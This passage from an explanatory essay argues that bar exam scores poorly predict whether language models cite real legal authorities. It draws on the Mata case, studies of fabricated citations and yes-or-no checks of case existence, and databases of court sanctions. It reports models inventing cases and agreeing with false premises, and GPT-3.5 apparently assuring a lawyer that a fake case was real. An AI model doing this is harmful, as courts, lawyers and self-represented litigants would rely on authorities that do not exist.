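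GPT-4 also generates text by prediction, so a lawyer who had given it the same prompts a month later, without retrieval, might have received invented cases too. The Mata record doesn't show whether this would have happened, because it contains no output known to be GPT-4's.

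## What the exam tests, and what later studies of legal citations found

The bar exam never requires candidates to find real decisions that support an argument, as Schwartz had to. The MBE lists the possible answers, the MPT provides the authorities, and an MEE essay can earn marks without naming a case. A model could therefore do well on all three parts without being able to name a real decision.

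Katz and colleagues expected the MPT to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because the model would have to ignore the real law it had learned. They were surprised that GPT-4, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT, largely avoided citing anything outside the Library. In the answers they discuss, ChatGPT lost marks for wrong conclusions and for citing the wrong section of a real reference work. ChatGPT belonged to the same GPT-3.5 generation that invented the Mata cases, so the exam provided little evidence of what either model would do without a Library.

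The researchers graded the multiple-choice section automatically by the answers chosen, so although some of its prompts included a request for a citation, an invented authority did not lower GPT-4's score.

### Why a pass means less for a model than for a graduate

Martínez doubts that the exam is a good proxy for legal competence, even in humans. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, he points out that the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practicing lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. He adds that candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it would on a law school admission test.

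States license people partly on this exam, so if a score of 298 is good enough for a person, it seems unfair to ask more of a program. This is a reasonable answer to Martínez's points about content and tasks, which count equally against human candidates. But states also normally require candidates to have a law degree, and often to pass a separate test of professional responsibility.

Examiners test a few skills and infer the rest. The inference is fairly safe for law graduates because they learn these skills together. Someone who learned the hearsay rule at law school also learned to look up a decision and read it before citing it. A graduate who didn't know of a relevant case would have to be deliberately dishonest to make one up.

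A language model can state legal rules correctly without being able to cite cases accurately. Many thousands of texts repeat the hearsay rule, while the volume and page number of an ordinary decision may appear in only a few. Training can therefore produce a model that states the rule correctly but fills in the citation with made-up numbers that look plausible. GPT-4's score is good evidence that it could recall and apply common rules, as the exam required, but weak evidence about its citations, because nobody had shown that models good at applying rules are also good at citing cases.

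Martínez also argues that GPT-4 in effect took the exam "open-book", since it retained so much of its training data. The comparison is only partly right, because a person with an open book can look up a page number and see when it isn't there, which GPT-4 can't do from memory.

### GPT-4's memory for cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of what language models know about American cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked four models simple questions about them, without retrieval. In one task, they gave the models the name of a real case and asked for its citation. The share of correct answers below is 100% minus the shares of errors and refusals they report.

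| Court | Model | Wrong citation | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | GPT-4 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Supreme Court | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| Appeals courts | GPT-4 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Appeals courts | GPT-3.5 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| District courts | GPT-4 | 61% | 39% | under 1% |
| District courts | GPT-3.5 | 70% | 30% | under 1% |

GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but was no better at recalling citations, though it was better at declining to answer. When the researchers put three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 declined to give a citation for 73% of the district court cases, compared with 5% for GPT-3.5.

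GPT-4 therefore had the same fault that produced the invented citations in Mata. Dahl and colleagues tested a version from November 2023, not the earlier one that took the exam, but the earlier version was probably not much better.

Dahl and colleagues also asked the models whether particular cases existed, including some they had made up, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong". GPT-4 did far better here, accepting only 3% of the fake appeals court cases as real, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5. But it also rejected between 17% and 24% of real cases, depending on the court. The researchers attribute this to a bias toward denying that any case exists. That seems too harsh, because a model that denied everything would have rejected far more of the real cases. However, "SolarFlare" may be easier to spot as fake than "Varghese", which had a realistic name and citation.

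The result also suggests that GPT-3.5 is the likelier source of the assurance to Schwartz that Varghese was real, since Varghese was supposedly an appeals court decision. The evidence is indirect because Schwartz asked in ordinary conversation, while the researchers required a yes or no answer.

Schwartz's prompts also assumed that supporting cases existed, and GPT-4 was not reliably better than GPT-3.5 at resisting false assumptions. When Dahl and colleagues asked what a justice had argued in a Supreme Court dissent that the justice never wrote, GPT-4 went along with the question 69% of the time and GPT-3.5 34%. When they asked what year the court overruled a decision that it had never overruled, GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) treats this as the most worrying risk for people without a lawyer, who may start from a mistaken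 idea of the law and get an answer that builds on it.

In the citation test, the researchers supplied the names of real cases, whereas Schwartz wanted ChatGPT to come up with cases itself. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) came closer to his situation in *Who Checks the Citations?*, where they had eight models write legal documents from 92 prompts modeled on filings that had gotten people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a different case. Each model had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so GPT-4 was not included.

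About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, even though these models mostly cited famous cases. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A brief usually contains several citations. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would include at least one hallucinated citation 94% of the time at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at GPT-4o's and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, so the true shares are likely lower.

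### Grading the answer and checking its citations

If exam scores were a good guide to citations, models with similar scores should invent authorities at similar rates. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) has the data needed to check this. Three models each answered 21 essay questions from the exam under three different prompts. Legal experts at a Japanese university graded the 189 answers, and a law graduate then checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers.

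The models did badly. The average grade was 25.6 out of 100, barely above the 25 below which a candidate fails outright. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 were false, or 66.9%, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. "False" here includes real authorities that a model misquoted. Combining the results for the three prompts gives these figures for each model:

| Model | Average grade | Laws and precedents mentioned | Share false |
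|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 29.9 | 1,807 | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29.9 | 801 | 11% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 16.9 | 408 | 11% |

Claude 3 Opus and o3 earned the same average grade, but o3's references were false more than twice as often. GPT-4o earned a much lower grade than Claude 3 Opus but had about the same share of false references. These are old models that wrote failing answers, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. But the comparison is the most direct evidence here that an exam grade can be a poor guide to whether the authorities a model cites are real.

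The graders' comments support this. Only seven comments on o3's answers mentioned invented laws or precedents, while the later check found 539 false references in those answers. Comments were optional, so the graders may have noticed more than they wrote down. Still, a grader judging the quality of an argument has little reason to look up each case.

Another limitation of multiple-choice exams is that one of the answers is always right, whereas a lawyer may be looking for support that doesn't exist, as Schwartz probably was. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do in that position. He took passages from real court opinions that cite an earlier case and asked models to pick what that case had decided from five options. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer.

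When the correct option was missing, the six text-generating models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% on the ordinary version of the test. Demir used mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better. Even so, his result shows a gap in what the MBE tests. A candidate's score depends on the number of correct answers, so a guess can only help, whereas in a brief a wrong guess is worse than a blank.

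### Retrieval

Retrieval helps because a model that can look up cases has less need to guess, but early commercial products fell well short of their advertising. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir notes that companies had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free.

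*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors in those figures as "incorrect or misgrounded answers", which includes answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support. The figures therefore don't mean that a sixth to a third of the answers contained invented cases.

More recent models invent citations much less often. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, found that the 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations when given a search tool. The rate depended on whether a model actually used the tool, and it reached 24% among models that rarely or never did.

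The Thai result may not carry over fully to American case law. The citations were to sections of statutes, and the Japanese study found that models were much less likely to get statutes wrong than precedents. The Thai researchers also counted a citation as sound if the section existed, whether or not it supported the answer.

That second problem is common in court, so someone still has to read the cases that a retrieval tool supplies, even when they are real. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted in a public database of AI errors, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. He also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

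Models can do some of this checking too. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the errors but scored only 55.0% on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It was good at finding nonexistent cases but caught only about half of the wrong page references. A lawyer could use such a tool to decide what to look up first, but would still have to check many false alarms.

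### Court cases since Mata

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the database that Demir used. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but lawyers still make the mistake that Schwartz and LoDuca made.

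One of them was a senior prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post quoting The Guardian. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

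These cases can't be turned into an error rate for AI. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and says that he does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. The number of cases he records depends on four things:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing a hallucination × share in which nobody removes it before filing × share in which a court notices and writes about it

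Nobody knows the first number, though it must be large. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The third factor depends on people rather than models. A lawyer who looks up every citation can use a model that often invents cases and never appear in the database, while a careless lawyer can end up there after a single error by a very good model.

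Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, but the latest figures will probably rise because he adds cases late. Subtracting these 1,390 cases from the total leaves 944 from before 2026, about 250 more than the database held in mid-December 2025.

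If the decline holds up while more lawyers use AI, the share of AI-assisted filings that end up in the database must be falling. Better models would lower that share, but so would more careful checking, or judges deciding that fake citations are no longer worth writing about.
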